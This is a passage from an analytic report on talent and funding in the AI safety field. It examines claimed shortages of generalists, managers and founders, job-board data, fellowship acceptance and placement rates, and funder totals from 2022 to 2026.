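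Organisations can get around this problem by hiring through personal contacts, as they do for research roles. In the earlier study, four participants said that they mainly hired generalists through people they knew, and all but one of the others implied it. This keeps out people who have spent their careers elsewhere, and a small organisation may never discover how many suitable candidates there are outside its network.

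### Committed juniors or experienced outsiders

When employers can't find people with everything they want, Topaz and colleagues would start with able, committed young people and give them experience. Several participants in the eight-interview study thought the field might already have enough such people and that it lacked professionals with years of judgement and outside contacts. The two views lead to different programmes, since the Generator Residency would do little about a shortage of people with 15 years' experience.

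Both accounts suit the people giving them. Topaz and colleagues were recruiting for a programme that develops people early in their careers, and the two interviewers had long careers outside the field. The leaders each group talked to may also have needed different kinds of staff. An organisation can train a recent graduate to run a student workshop, but probably not to negotiate with a government department.

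Whether outsiders are a realistic option depends largely on how fast they can learn. Several participants said that for most generalist jobs, a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One described a senior recruit with no background in the field who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation thought that learning this fast would take a lot of individual mentoring, which he doubted anyone provided. He suspected that people who made such claims had low standards.

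His main reason was mostly about what came after the first job. A specialist such as an accountant may be happy to remain one, but someone who manages programmes will expect promotion, and will then have to choose between strategies that depend on conflicting views of AI risk. A short summary of those views can make people think they understand them when they don't. 80,000 Hours had made a similar point in 2018, observing that people hired for operations often took on wider responsibilities.

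Weeks may well be enough for outsiders in hard operations and in jobs that mostly involve dealing with outside institutions. The evidence for more demanding jobs is thin, consisting of general impressions and one successful recruit, described by someone at the organisation concerned. Nobody has tracked how a group of outsiders was doing after a year. Participants disagreed about research managers. One said a strong project manager would struggle without knowing the research, and another said seniority mattered more.

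### Do employers screen too narrowly?

The experienced professionals in the follow-up study explained the empty posts differently. They said employers were rejecting people who could do the job. One went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of tests, for a job managing a small team. Nine said they didn't know what employers were looking for. Several people in AI safety had told a reader with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid for the field, although her work had mostly meant making decisions quickly with too little information.

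Five interviewees on the hiring side agreed with part of the rejected applicants' complaint. Their agreement is stronger evidence than the applicants' own accounts, because rejected applicants are not neutral judges of hiring and most of these volunteered after reading an article about how hard it was to get in. The five interviewees described questions that were meant to reveal a candidate's values but tested familiarity with the community, such as by asking which events the person had attended. Three organisations admitted that they found outside experience hard to interpret.

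Employers can reply that caution is sensible when a bad appointment does more damage than a vacancy. A reader who had worked in regulated financial services said that employers there accept some bad appointments as a normal part of business and see leaving a post empty as the bigger risk. But a bank can move a disappointing manager to another department, which an organisation of ten people can't do. The small organisation's only operations manager may also have access to the bank account, the personnel files and every contract. The argument for taking more chances is stronger for junior posts with closer supervision.

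Better tests would help with either problem, because a good test can identify both an unknown candidate who would do well and a weak candidate with a polished CV. Practical work tests were the closest thing to a shared method in the eight-interview study. Even employers who disagreed about commitment and experience used them for operations jobs. A test has to resemble the job, but at least one organisation had tested candidates on skills that its job description barely mentioned.

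The unpaid work needed to prove oneself may also discourage suitable people. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026) is by a freelance web designer who treated her paid work as a side project for six months. She redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses, attended events and followed the career advice she received. After six months she had promising leads but no paid contract. Advisers had repeatedly told her to write in public, but she doubted that this was a good test of people who don't write for a living. Someone who wanted to hire generalists agreed, and said applicants should show that they could do the job they wanted.

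A third person in that discussion rejected the idea of a shortage, arguing that employers could make such demands only because there were too many applicants and too little money to hire them. That is probably right about some kinds of work, including web design, which leaders had already stopped listing as a need by 2018. But it doesn't explain why an organisation leaves a funded vacancy empty for months. To tell a shortage of money from a shortage of suitable people, we would need to know which of these jobs had funding, what they paid and whom the employers turned down.

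Hiring more staff would not solve all of these organisations' operational problems, because if people take what they know with them when they leave, each replacement has to start again. One participant in the eight-interview study joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to trace them through a chain of former employees.

### Research managers and executives

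Senior management may be the most serious part of the generalist shortage. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (January 2026) called research management a substantial bottleneck in technical AI safety. Research managers need some knowledge of the research, experience of managing people and good social skills, and many people who have all three would rather do research. According to the article, research managers often don't have to be great researchers, and project managers and executive coaches can do the job well.

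The article also said that the field lacked executives, and encouraged people who had managed and expanded a team of 30 or more to apply even if they had little direct experience with AI. Few people already in AI safety can have done this, because few of its nonprofits are that large. The employers who told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that they couldn't find chiefs of staff had a related problem, because that job also requires a mix of skills that people usually learn inside a growing organisation.

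80,000 Hours based the article mainly on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, and said his views matched what it heard from other leaders. The article therefore provides little independent support for MATS's own interviews, in which mid-sized organisations asked for Amplifiers. The eight-interview study is more useful because it describes what organisations do when they can't find a manager. At one organisation, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty and were using courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people. At another, people without an operations background ran operations, and others had to correct their work.

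Turning a researcher into a manager fills the vacancy but leaves the group with one fewer researcher, possibly one of the few who can supervise juniors. In the hypothetical group above, where the director's time was the limit, having a senior researcher take over the administration would let the group keep hiring, but it might no longer be able to supervise its new staff. Hiring a manager from outside adds capacity without this loss, provided that senior researchers don't have to spend months explaining the work.

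### The case for more organisations

Even a well-managed organisation can grow only so fast, so some people have concluded that the field needs more organisations. The best-known argument for this is Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). Hobbhahn had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and warned readers that this made him biased.

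His hiring round had attracted many more good candidates than Apollo could take. He guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places. The lower figure counted people who could contribute within a month, and the higher figure included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method for either estimate. One reader, a senior data scientist who had led a team, wrote that AI safety organisations had been rejecting him for a year and a half. He later added that the discussion had led to a good job.

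Hobbhahn also calculated how fast the field would have to grow to match the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000. He put the number of people working full-time on alignment at 100 to 500, so reaching that scale by around 2040 would require tenfold growth every five years. He preferred tenfold growth every two years because he expected powerful AI sooner, but he thought existing organisations could manage it only about every four years. Headcounts of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 suggest that growth has been much slower, at a rate that would take about seven years to increase the field tenfold.

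He thought that failed organisations would do the field little harm, since most of their staff would otherwise not have been working on AI safety and could look for other jobs in the field afterwards. He answered the objection that mentors were scarce by saying that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies and had few chances to teach newcomers. He expected new organisations to give them those chances and to let promising juniors learn to supervise by doing it.

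Whether a new organisation adds mentorship capacity depends on its founder. If a senior researcher who supervises three juniors leaves to start a new group and supervises three there, the field has the same mentorship capacity and another organisation to run. The field gains capacity if the founder has management experience from another industry, or comes from a company that has frozen its headcount. The number of new organisations would therefore be a poor measure of success.

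New organisations also need operations staff. Hobbhahn had expected this to be a problem, but he stopped worrying after starting Apollo because he found many good people looking for such work and plenty of outside help. He blamed earlier difficulties on employers who had treated operations as the jobs that nobody else wanted. His experience is hard to reconcile with what Topaz and colleagues reported three years later. The market may have changed, or a founder with an exciting new project may find recruitment easier than most employers do.

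Some readers thought more organisations would bring new risks, such as leaks of dangerous information or accidental help to companies building more powerful AI. One suggested creating new groups inside existing organisations, under their control. Ajeya Cotra, who was responsible for technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that new organisations often ran into complications that academic projects didn't, especially when their founders were young. Open Philanthropy therefore set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to train or study.

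### Kidd's claim that the field undervalues founders

In late 2025 Ryan Kidd tried to explain why AI safety did not have more founders. He argued that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organisations, and often pays researchers more too, so ambitious people do research or leave. He also thought that worry about AI catastrophe tends to attract cautious, theoretical people, while starting an organisation requires a willingness to take risks. Kidd noted that he was a founder and field-builder himself, and that he had less evidence for many of his claims than he would have liked.

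Kidd reported that applications to mentor MATS fellows were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications to become fellows by 1.8, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing by only 1.25. Over three years at those rates, mentor applications would grow almost elevenfold and fellow applications almost sixfold, while the number of researchers would about double. He concluded that founders and training programmes were the main constraint.

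The figures show that interest is growing faster than employment, but not why. Too few founders, too little money, hiring freezes at large companies or a rise in weak applications would each produce that pattern. Mentor applications also rose, although MATS's interviews had found a shortage of people able to supervise. Perhaps many researchers will mentor someone for a few months but can't offer a job afterwards, or many of the new applicants are too inexperienced to be good mentors.

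The argument about status is harder to judge. Kidd named eight successful founders, including Beth Barnes of METR, Buck Shlegeris and Hobbhahn, and noted that they worked in research-heavy roles. He took this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige more than building things. But a young person who admires these founders could just as easily conclude that founding an organisation is a good way to become respected. Kidd's argument applies better to people who start training programmes or provide offices, who are much less well known.

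Kidd also blamed grantmakers, saying they had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organisations for fear of lowering the field's quality. He argued that funders and selective programmes could keep their standards high however many people became interested. High standards protect the quality of research, but they don't supply the managers a fast-growing organisation needs. The January 2026 article by 80,000 Hours, which relied mainly on Kidd, also said the field lacked founders.

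### What incubators have measured

Incubators help people start organisations, so they should know whether founders are scarce. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, a proposal for a programme starting in early 2024, argued that existing organisations were growing too slowly. Catalyze had been asking promising people who had started organisations, or wanted to, what was standing in their way, so it apparently knew of founders who needed help at that point. When it advertised for staff in 2025, it said that funding existed and that the main problem was a lack of talented founders.

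Catalyze's pilot attracted more than 200 applicants and produced 11 organisations. Participants said that the programme had either made their organisation possible or saved them an average of 11 months. These results are encouraging for the programme, but the published figures don't show how many good founders Catalyze turned away, so they fit either a shortage of good founders or a shortage of places or money for them.

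BlueDot's *Incubator Week*, a five-day programme for pairs of potential founders, is also based on the claim that AI safety needs more founders. Its 50 past participants have raised over $10 million from outside funders, and BlueDot offers grants of up to $200,000 to those it wants to back. It also pays $2,000 to anyone who refers a person it accepts. This suggests that BlueDot finds suitable people hard to reach, since it would have little reason to pay for referrals if it already had more good applicants than it could use. However, it may be able to fill its places and want a better choice of candidates.

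Other programmes have opened since. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 fellowship, and Constellation runs a six-month residency in Berkeley for three to six founding teams. Founders and incubators say there is a shortage of founders, but nobody has measured it yet. An incubator could do so by publishing how many applicants met its standard, how many of those it had room for and how many later raised money.

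Some new founders may be people whom existing organisations didn't hire. Of the 18 professionals in the follow-up study, five had started building something of their own after months of trying the usual routes, and three more were considering it. One interviewee worried that this would leave the field with many small, disconnected projects when promising existing ones needed help to grow. The same person thought trying many things at once might still be the best strategy available, since nobody knows which will work.

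## Job postings, application numbers and placement records

Leaders may misjudge what their organisations lack, so it helps to compare their answers with what employers and applicants do. Job advertisements list the skills employers look for, and fellowship records show how many people apply and how many get in. Public profiles show where some fellows work afterwards.

### Three years of job postings

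Weronika Zurek, then a field-building fellow at Constellation, analysed 3,654 postings for AI safety and security jobs that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026, using data supplied by 80,000 Hours. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills the job requires, so the shares of postings with each tag add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Skill | Postings | Share of all postings |
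|---|---|---|
| Research | 1,571 | 43% |
| Policy | 890 | 24% |
| Software engineering | 758 | 21% |
| Operations | 702 | 19% |
| Information security | 683 | 19% |
| Management | 512 | 14% |

Research is the most common tag, but 57 per cent of postings don't have it. By Topaz and colleagues' figures, only 11 to 13 per cent of fellows in 2026 were training for anything other than research. This contrast supports their argument about generalists better than a count of fellowships does. But many of the 2,083 postings without a research tag were not for generalists, since at least 656 had a tag for software engineering or information security.

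The operations figure is too high because, until mid-2024, 80,000 Hours had no tag for strategy and put strategy jobs under operations. Zurek had the AI model Claude estimate the true number of operations jobs from the ratio between the two tags after the change. The result was about 554, or 15 per cent of postings, but she considers it unreliable because the ratio may have been quite different in earlier years. The new tag would also make operations postings appear to decline even if employers' demand had stayed the same.

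### What different employers advertise for

Zurek also sorted some employers by type, using simple rules such as whether the name included "university". The four groups in the table account for 1,700 postings, which is less than half of the total. The rest include postings from many small companies.

| Employer | Postings | Most common skills |
|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
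| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Government and other public bodies | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |

The AI companies ask for information security more often than for any other skill. Zurek notes elsewhere that respondents to a 2023 survey often named security experts as particularly needed, and that few programmes train people for this work. There may be a real shortage, but the companies also need security staff for ordinary commercial reasons, and the board covers security jobs as well as safety jobs. These postings are therefore weak evidence on whether safety research lacks people.

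The government figures combine two different kinds of employer. The UK AI Security Institute placed 215 of the 386 postings and asked for software engineering in a third of them. The other public bodies asked for software engineering in only 12 per cent of their postings and for policy in 75 per cent.

The 53 nonprofits advertised fewer than three jobs each per year. Only 30 of their postings in three years had tags for both management and operations, the combination closest to a head of operations. Senior jobs often don't appear on public job boards, so the real number is higher. Still, a shortage of heads of operations could hold back many organisations even if there were only a few dozen vacancies, and a programme that trained hundreds of generalists a year could easily produce more than the nonprofits could hire.

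### Leadership posts

Zurek identified 349 leadership posts at 142 organisations in the data by looking for words such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the job title. Management appears in 52 per cent of the posts, operations in 36 per cent, policy in 34 per cent and strategy in 27 per cent. Research appears in only 9 per cent and software engineering in 3 per cent. Zurek concluded that turning researchers into leaders is probably the wrong way to fill these posts.

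The tags are too crude to support that conclusion. Nearly half of the leadership postings have no management tag, although most directors and heads of department presumably manage something. A missing research tag likewise doesn't mean that the employer would accept somebody who knows nothing about the research. Zurek herself warns that some of the posts may require technical knowledge that the tags don't record.

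Some employers prefer researchers. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an experienced hiring manager compared two imaginary candidates for a management job, one who had risen through AI safety research and one with an MBA who had managed people at a technology company. The hiring manager would choose the researcher, because an organisation can train a researcher to manage adequately but can't give the other candidate enough technical understanding to set priorities. This reasoning applies best to research teams, and many of the 349 posts were probably in policy or operations, where a research background would matter less.

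### Why a posting is not a shortage

The number of postings depends on how often employers advertise, which has little to do with how hard the jobs are to fill. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who stay for five years on average and 20 operations staff who stay for one. Each group would produce 20 vacancies a year, so demand for the two would look equal from the postings, even if every vacancy had plenty of good candidates. A job filled in two weeks also counts the same as one that stays open for a year.

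Zurek lists several other limits. Employers fill many jobs without advertising, and a posting may be for several hires or repeat an earlier advertisement. Some postings only invite people to express interest. The board also includes only jobs that 80,000 Hours thinks could do a lot of good, so the totals depend partly on its staff's opinions about which work matters.

The board covers a wider field than the usual headcounts. It had about 1,200 postings a year, more than the total of about 1,100 people working in AI safety in the 2025 headcount. Zurek had never heard of most of the 540 employers on the board. Shares of these postings are therefore a poor guide to the needs of the few dozen nonprofits that depend on AI safety funders.

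### How many people fellowships admit

In May 2026 Zurek also published a review of the evidence on talent. She reports that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish research programmes in 2026. The admission figures come from a study of her own that she had not yet published, so readers can't check which programmes she included or how she measured their capacity. The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 matches the one by Topaz and colleagues, but Topaz commented on a draft of the review, so the two figures are probably not independent.

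Some programmes have published their acceptance rates. A ten-person fellowship in Cape Town accepted about one applicant in 100, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. At MATS, the rate fell from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, as someone at the organisation reported in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The 2025 rate was about 7 per cent among applicants who completed every stage. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27 per cent for winter 2026.

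About 2,200 people applied to MATS's summer 2026 programme and about 120, or 5.5 per cent, received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's own application records. MATS moved to three programmes a year in 2026, so it may now be adding places as fast as interest grows.

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* describes fellowships duplicating one another's work by reviewing the same candidates. Suppose five programmes each have 100 places and the same 3,000 people apply to all five. Each programme would accept 3.3 per cent of its applicants, but if nobody attended more than one, 500 of the 3,000, or almost 17 per cent, would get in somewhere.

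### Whether rejected applicants were unsuitable

A low admission rate could mean that most applicants are weak or that a programme has too few places for the good ones. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, half as many as received offers, so it apparently had more good applicants than places. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), which compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, found that some programmes write separately to "near misses", people they would have accepted if there had been room. Horizon, which places people in American policy jobs, invites its best rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

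More room would not help the programmes with empty places, which must have either received too few good applications or failed to recognise some of the good ones. Zurek thinks the second is a real risk, because a programme with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. She adds that people who run fellowships are usually sceptical of letting AI review CVs. MATS nevertheless had a language model grade the first two stages in summer 2026.

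MATS's records give some idea of how well its selection process predicts the ratings mentors give fellows during the programme. The information in fellows' applications accounted for between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings.

These figures probably understate how useful the applications are, because mentors rate only the people who got in. If nearly all fellows did well on the coding test, differences in their scores can't explain much of the variation in their ratings, even if applicants with very low scores would have struggled. The results suggest that MATS can't reliably rank its strongest applicants, but they aren't evidence that the people it rejected were just as good on average.

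It is also unclear whether greater selectivity has produced better fellows. *The bar at MATS* says that mentor ratings have risen consistently, but according to *MATS fellow selection*, the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026. Both could be true if the improvement came earlier. Mentors may also have come to expect more, in which case fellows' work could have improved while ratings stayed steady.

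Senior researchers find it hard to identify the best people too. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, discusses a test in which a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers twice. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes for individuals had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average. An employer who rejects hundreds of juniors has therefore probably rejected some who would have done very well, though nobody can say how many.

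### Fellows compared with jobs

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in late 2025. The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, roughly 230 a year. Even if it grew twice as fast in 2026, there would be four or five fellows for every additional job.

The true competition is less severe than that, because organisations also have to replace people who leave, and some fellows return to university or take jobs that the headcount excludes. Some people are also counted more than once because they attend several programmes. But these corrections are unlikely to close such a large gap. For junior researchers as a group, the number of candidates does not look like the binding constraint. This is consistent with employers telling MATS that there was a shortage of people to supervise junior researchers.

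Zurek found 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy and guessed that several hundred people finish them each year. At least a few of these programmes also left places empty. The field had about 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work in 2025, so the number of new fellows is again large compared with the number of jobs. Policy may still be different, because many of its jobs are tied to one place and there may be local shortages that the totals don't show.

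### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 per cent founded organisations. In the largest independent tally, *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI, ERA in Cambridge and Talos, which prepares people for policy work in Europe. He found that around 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

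Clay called the result preliminary and said he had produced it very quickly. He used AI tools to extract the data and decided case by case whether someone worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The profiles included people who were still on a fellowship, which could inflate the figure. He estimated that about 30 fellows worked at the large AI companies outside the safety teams.

A bigger problem is that Clay could find only alumni who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he thought was between a third and a half of them. He found 218 people from MATS, which claimed 446 alumni. A reader suggested that people who leave AI are more likely to remove the fellowship from their profiles. If Clay found half of all alumni and 80 per cent of those stayed, the share of all alumni who stayed could be anywhere from 40 to 90 per cent. If he found only a third, the range would be 27 to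 93 per cent.

The nine programmes are also among the most selective. MATS supplied a third of the profiles, and Clay chose programmes whose graduates he expected to be ready for jobs. Zurek doubts that the rate across all such fellowships is much above 80 per cent and sees several reasons why it might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. The size of the field is another reason for doubt. If 80 per cent of the fellows finishing in 2026 went on to work in AI safety, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in one year, more than it employed in total in 2025.

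Clay also found that 11 per cent of alumni had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20 per cent at ERA and 7 per cent at MATS. He thought repeat fellowships looked inefficient. Others replied that some people need six months of support rather than three, and compared a second fellowship to a student's second internship. One reader wondered how many people return mainly for the money. Someone who moves from one fellowship to the next has stayed in AI safety but has not yet found a job in the field.

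A survey of MATS alumni gives even higher figures, but they are hard to interpret. *Where do MATS alumni go*, part of the same unsigned analysis, reports that in each cohort between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents had a connection with an AI safety organisation, and between 50 and 100 per cent had one with a leading AI company. Most people don't have two full-time jobs, so the figures can't simply describe current employers. Each cohort had between four and 20 respondents, and the analysis warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

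Other programmes' figures are no easier to compare. Thomas-Walters found that LASR Labs, a technical research programme, claims in its recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos gives 70 per cent, or 58 of 83 people, in an appeal for donations. BlueDot says 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. Different definitions may explain as much of the variation in these figures as differences between the programmes.

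### What would have happened without the fellowship

None of these figures measures how many people joined the field because of the fellowships. Thomas-Walters examined 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their claims.

She argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have entered without the programme and the employer could not have hired someone equally good. If many suitable juniors compete for each research job, the employer probably could have hired someone equally good. A fellowship might then place nearly all its fellows while adding little to the field's output. The same placement rate for experienced managers would be much stronger evidence that a programme adds to the field, if employers can't find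 such managers themselves.

In a MATS survey of its alumni, which had a 46 per cent response rate, 78 per cent said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway. Ryan Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to speed up talented people's careers, and that these people would presumably take a better offer if they had one. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results.

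Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so if more of those who got in are working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. Programmes already have the application scores, and most of the career information is public. Cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data and make sure applicants' consent or data-protection law allowed it.

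Kidd objected to a different suggestion, to admit some of the best applicants at random, because he thought MATS should not choose weaker fellows when powerful AI might be only a few years away. The comparison at the cut-off avoids this problem because it uses decisions that programmes have already made. But many people who narrowly miss one fellowship probably join another, so the comparison would partly measure the advantage of one fellowship over another, and could make fellowships as a whole look less useful than they are.

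### Better measures of a shortage

To tell whether employers lack suitable people, we would need to know how long posts stay open, what they pay, how many candidates meet the standard and how many refuse an offer. Some employers, such as METR, publish salaries in their advertisements, but nobody seems to have collected these across the field and matched them with hiring results. Zurek's review covers about three years of published material and contains no figures on time to fill or refused offers. Its only evidence on leadership posts is reports that a few organisations had searched for a long time. Kairos is building a database through which programmes could share information about participants and job applicants who consent. That could help show what happens to rejected applicants, but employers would still have to report which posts they failed to fill and what pay they had offered.

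## Funding totals from 2022 to 2026

Some leaders say that AI safety lacks people, not money, and grant records can partly test this claim. If they are right, funding should have grown faster than the field's staff costs, and good projects should seldom fail for lack of a grant. Funding grew faster than staff costs in 2025 and 2026 but not in 2023 or 2024, and some promising projects still lacked money in 2026.

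### The Future Fund and the shortage of 2023

AI safety had very little funding in its early years. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which compiles grant data up to 2024, cites the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate that spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on it in 2019.

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched a charity called the Future Fund. McAleese estimates that it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects by August, which is 70 per cent of what Open Philanthropy gave in all of 2023. The largest grants included $5 million for the research organisation Ought and $1.5 million for theoretical work at Cornell University. The fund accepted only about 4 per cent of proposals.

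FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its Future Fund closed. Organisations that had counted on promised grants never received them, and many that had received money after 11 August had to return it. A group that hired someone in September with a Future Fund grant could therefore have owed money it had already paid in salary.

*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* describes significant changes in EA and AI safety funding during 2023, though some of the figures it cites had not been checked. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported individuals and small groups, publicly appealed for donations that year because it was unusually short of money. Its median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, so its shortage mainly affected newcomers and independent researchers. The fund planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024 but gave only $5 million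 to $6 million, which could reflect a lack of money or too few grantmakers.

The three main funders gave about $80 million to AI safety in 2023, according to McAleese's figures: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024 the three gave about $81 million, according to a table in the discussion of McAleese's overview: $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from SFF and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF reports a much higher total of $41 million for all its grants in 2024, so the apparent lack of growth may be partly due to missing data.

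Some established programmes could still have used more money at the end of 2024. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists MATS and Tarbell, which trains journalists, among those that could have hosted more fellows. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, was $1 million short. According to the post, each extra fellow would probably be worth less than the last, but funding the places would still be a reasonable use of money.

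### What funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026

The most complete recent figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a public platform for funding projects and includes itself in the table. Many of the numbers are best guesses, and those for 2026 are based on very different kinds of information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
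|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its plan for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; in June it was finalising over $130M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring material it has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The most it plans to give, across several causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | A plan in a job advertisement |
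| SFF | $35M | $64M | Its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | What it expects from its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An estimate |
| BlueDot | $0 | $11M | Grants up to November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10M | One year of a €50M commitment |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Grants up to November, extended to a full year |
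| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | An estimate; it replaced the Long-Term Future Fund |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Manifund's separate database of AI safety grants contains $3.5 billion in grants since 2007, so the amount expected in 2026 equals more than half of that total.

Manifund warns that the table counts some money twice. When Coefficient gives money to BlueDot and BlueDot passes it on to someone changing careers, the same dollars appear in both funders' rows. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. The four funders most likely to be passing on other funders' money (Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund) account for only $68 million of the 2026 total, so leaving them out would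 lower it by less than 4 per cent.

A larger problem is that the 2026 column mixes grants already made with grants that are only planned or hoped for. Estimates of Longview's total for the year have ranged from $200 million to $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so part of the $250 million would fund work that the field's headcounts leave out.

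Coefficient's $1 billion is the most important figure, and public grant listings and announcements account for about half of it. By mid-October, its two relevant funds listed 2026 grants worth $287 million. Coefficient had also announced $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, over $70 million across two years for the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for a new institute. These total roughly $527 million, some of it for 2027 or later.

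Coefficient will probably pay some of the rest of its money for catastrophic risks after 2026. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion that year across all causes. About half of that is for global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That would leave only about $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare.

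### Whether funding grew faster than the field

By a rough calculation, funding per person in the field more than doubled. The three main funders gave $80 million in 2023, which comes to $200,000 for each of the roughly 400 people in the field in 2022. In 2025 the field had about 1,100 people, and $566 million comes to more than $500,000 each. If an employee costs an organisation about twice their salary, as McAleese assumes, the first per-person amount would support an average salary of $100,000 and the second an average of over $250,000.

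The true increase was smaller. Manifund covers more funders and more kinds of work than McAleese, and some of the 2025 grants will last for several years. Part of the money pays for computing or for university researchers who aren't included in the headcount. But Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building alone. That is over five times McAleese's figure for all of Coefficient's AI safety grants in 2024, so differences in definition are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

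If the field kept growing at its 2022–2025 rate, it would have about 1,500 people in late 2026, and $1.85 billion would be about $1.2 million per person. Organisations could hardly spend that much on their existing staff, so either much of the money will go to computing, new institutions and related causes, or funders will not spend it all in 2026.

These figures support the leaders at the 2026 Summit who wrote that funding was no longer the binding constraint, at least for the field on average. They also suggest that the same statement would have been doubtful in 2023. They don't show how the money was distributed, so funding could still have been the binding constraint for some organisations.

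### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* gives an offer price of $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Several groups of people, and the company itself, had promised some of their shares to charity.

| Source | Approximate value | What must happen before AI safety groups receive any |
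|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112B | The founders keep their promise and choose AI safety |
| Employees' pledges | $23B | Employees hand over the shares and choose AI safety |
| Company matching | $53B | Employees make the gifts that Anthropic has agreed to match |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80B | Anthropic decides to spend the money on AI safety |

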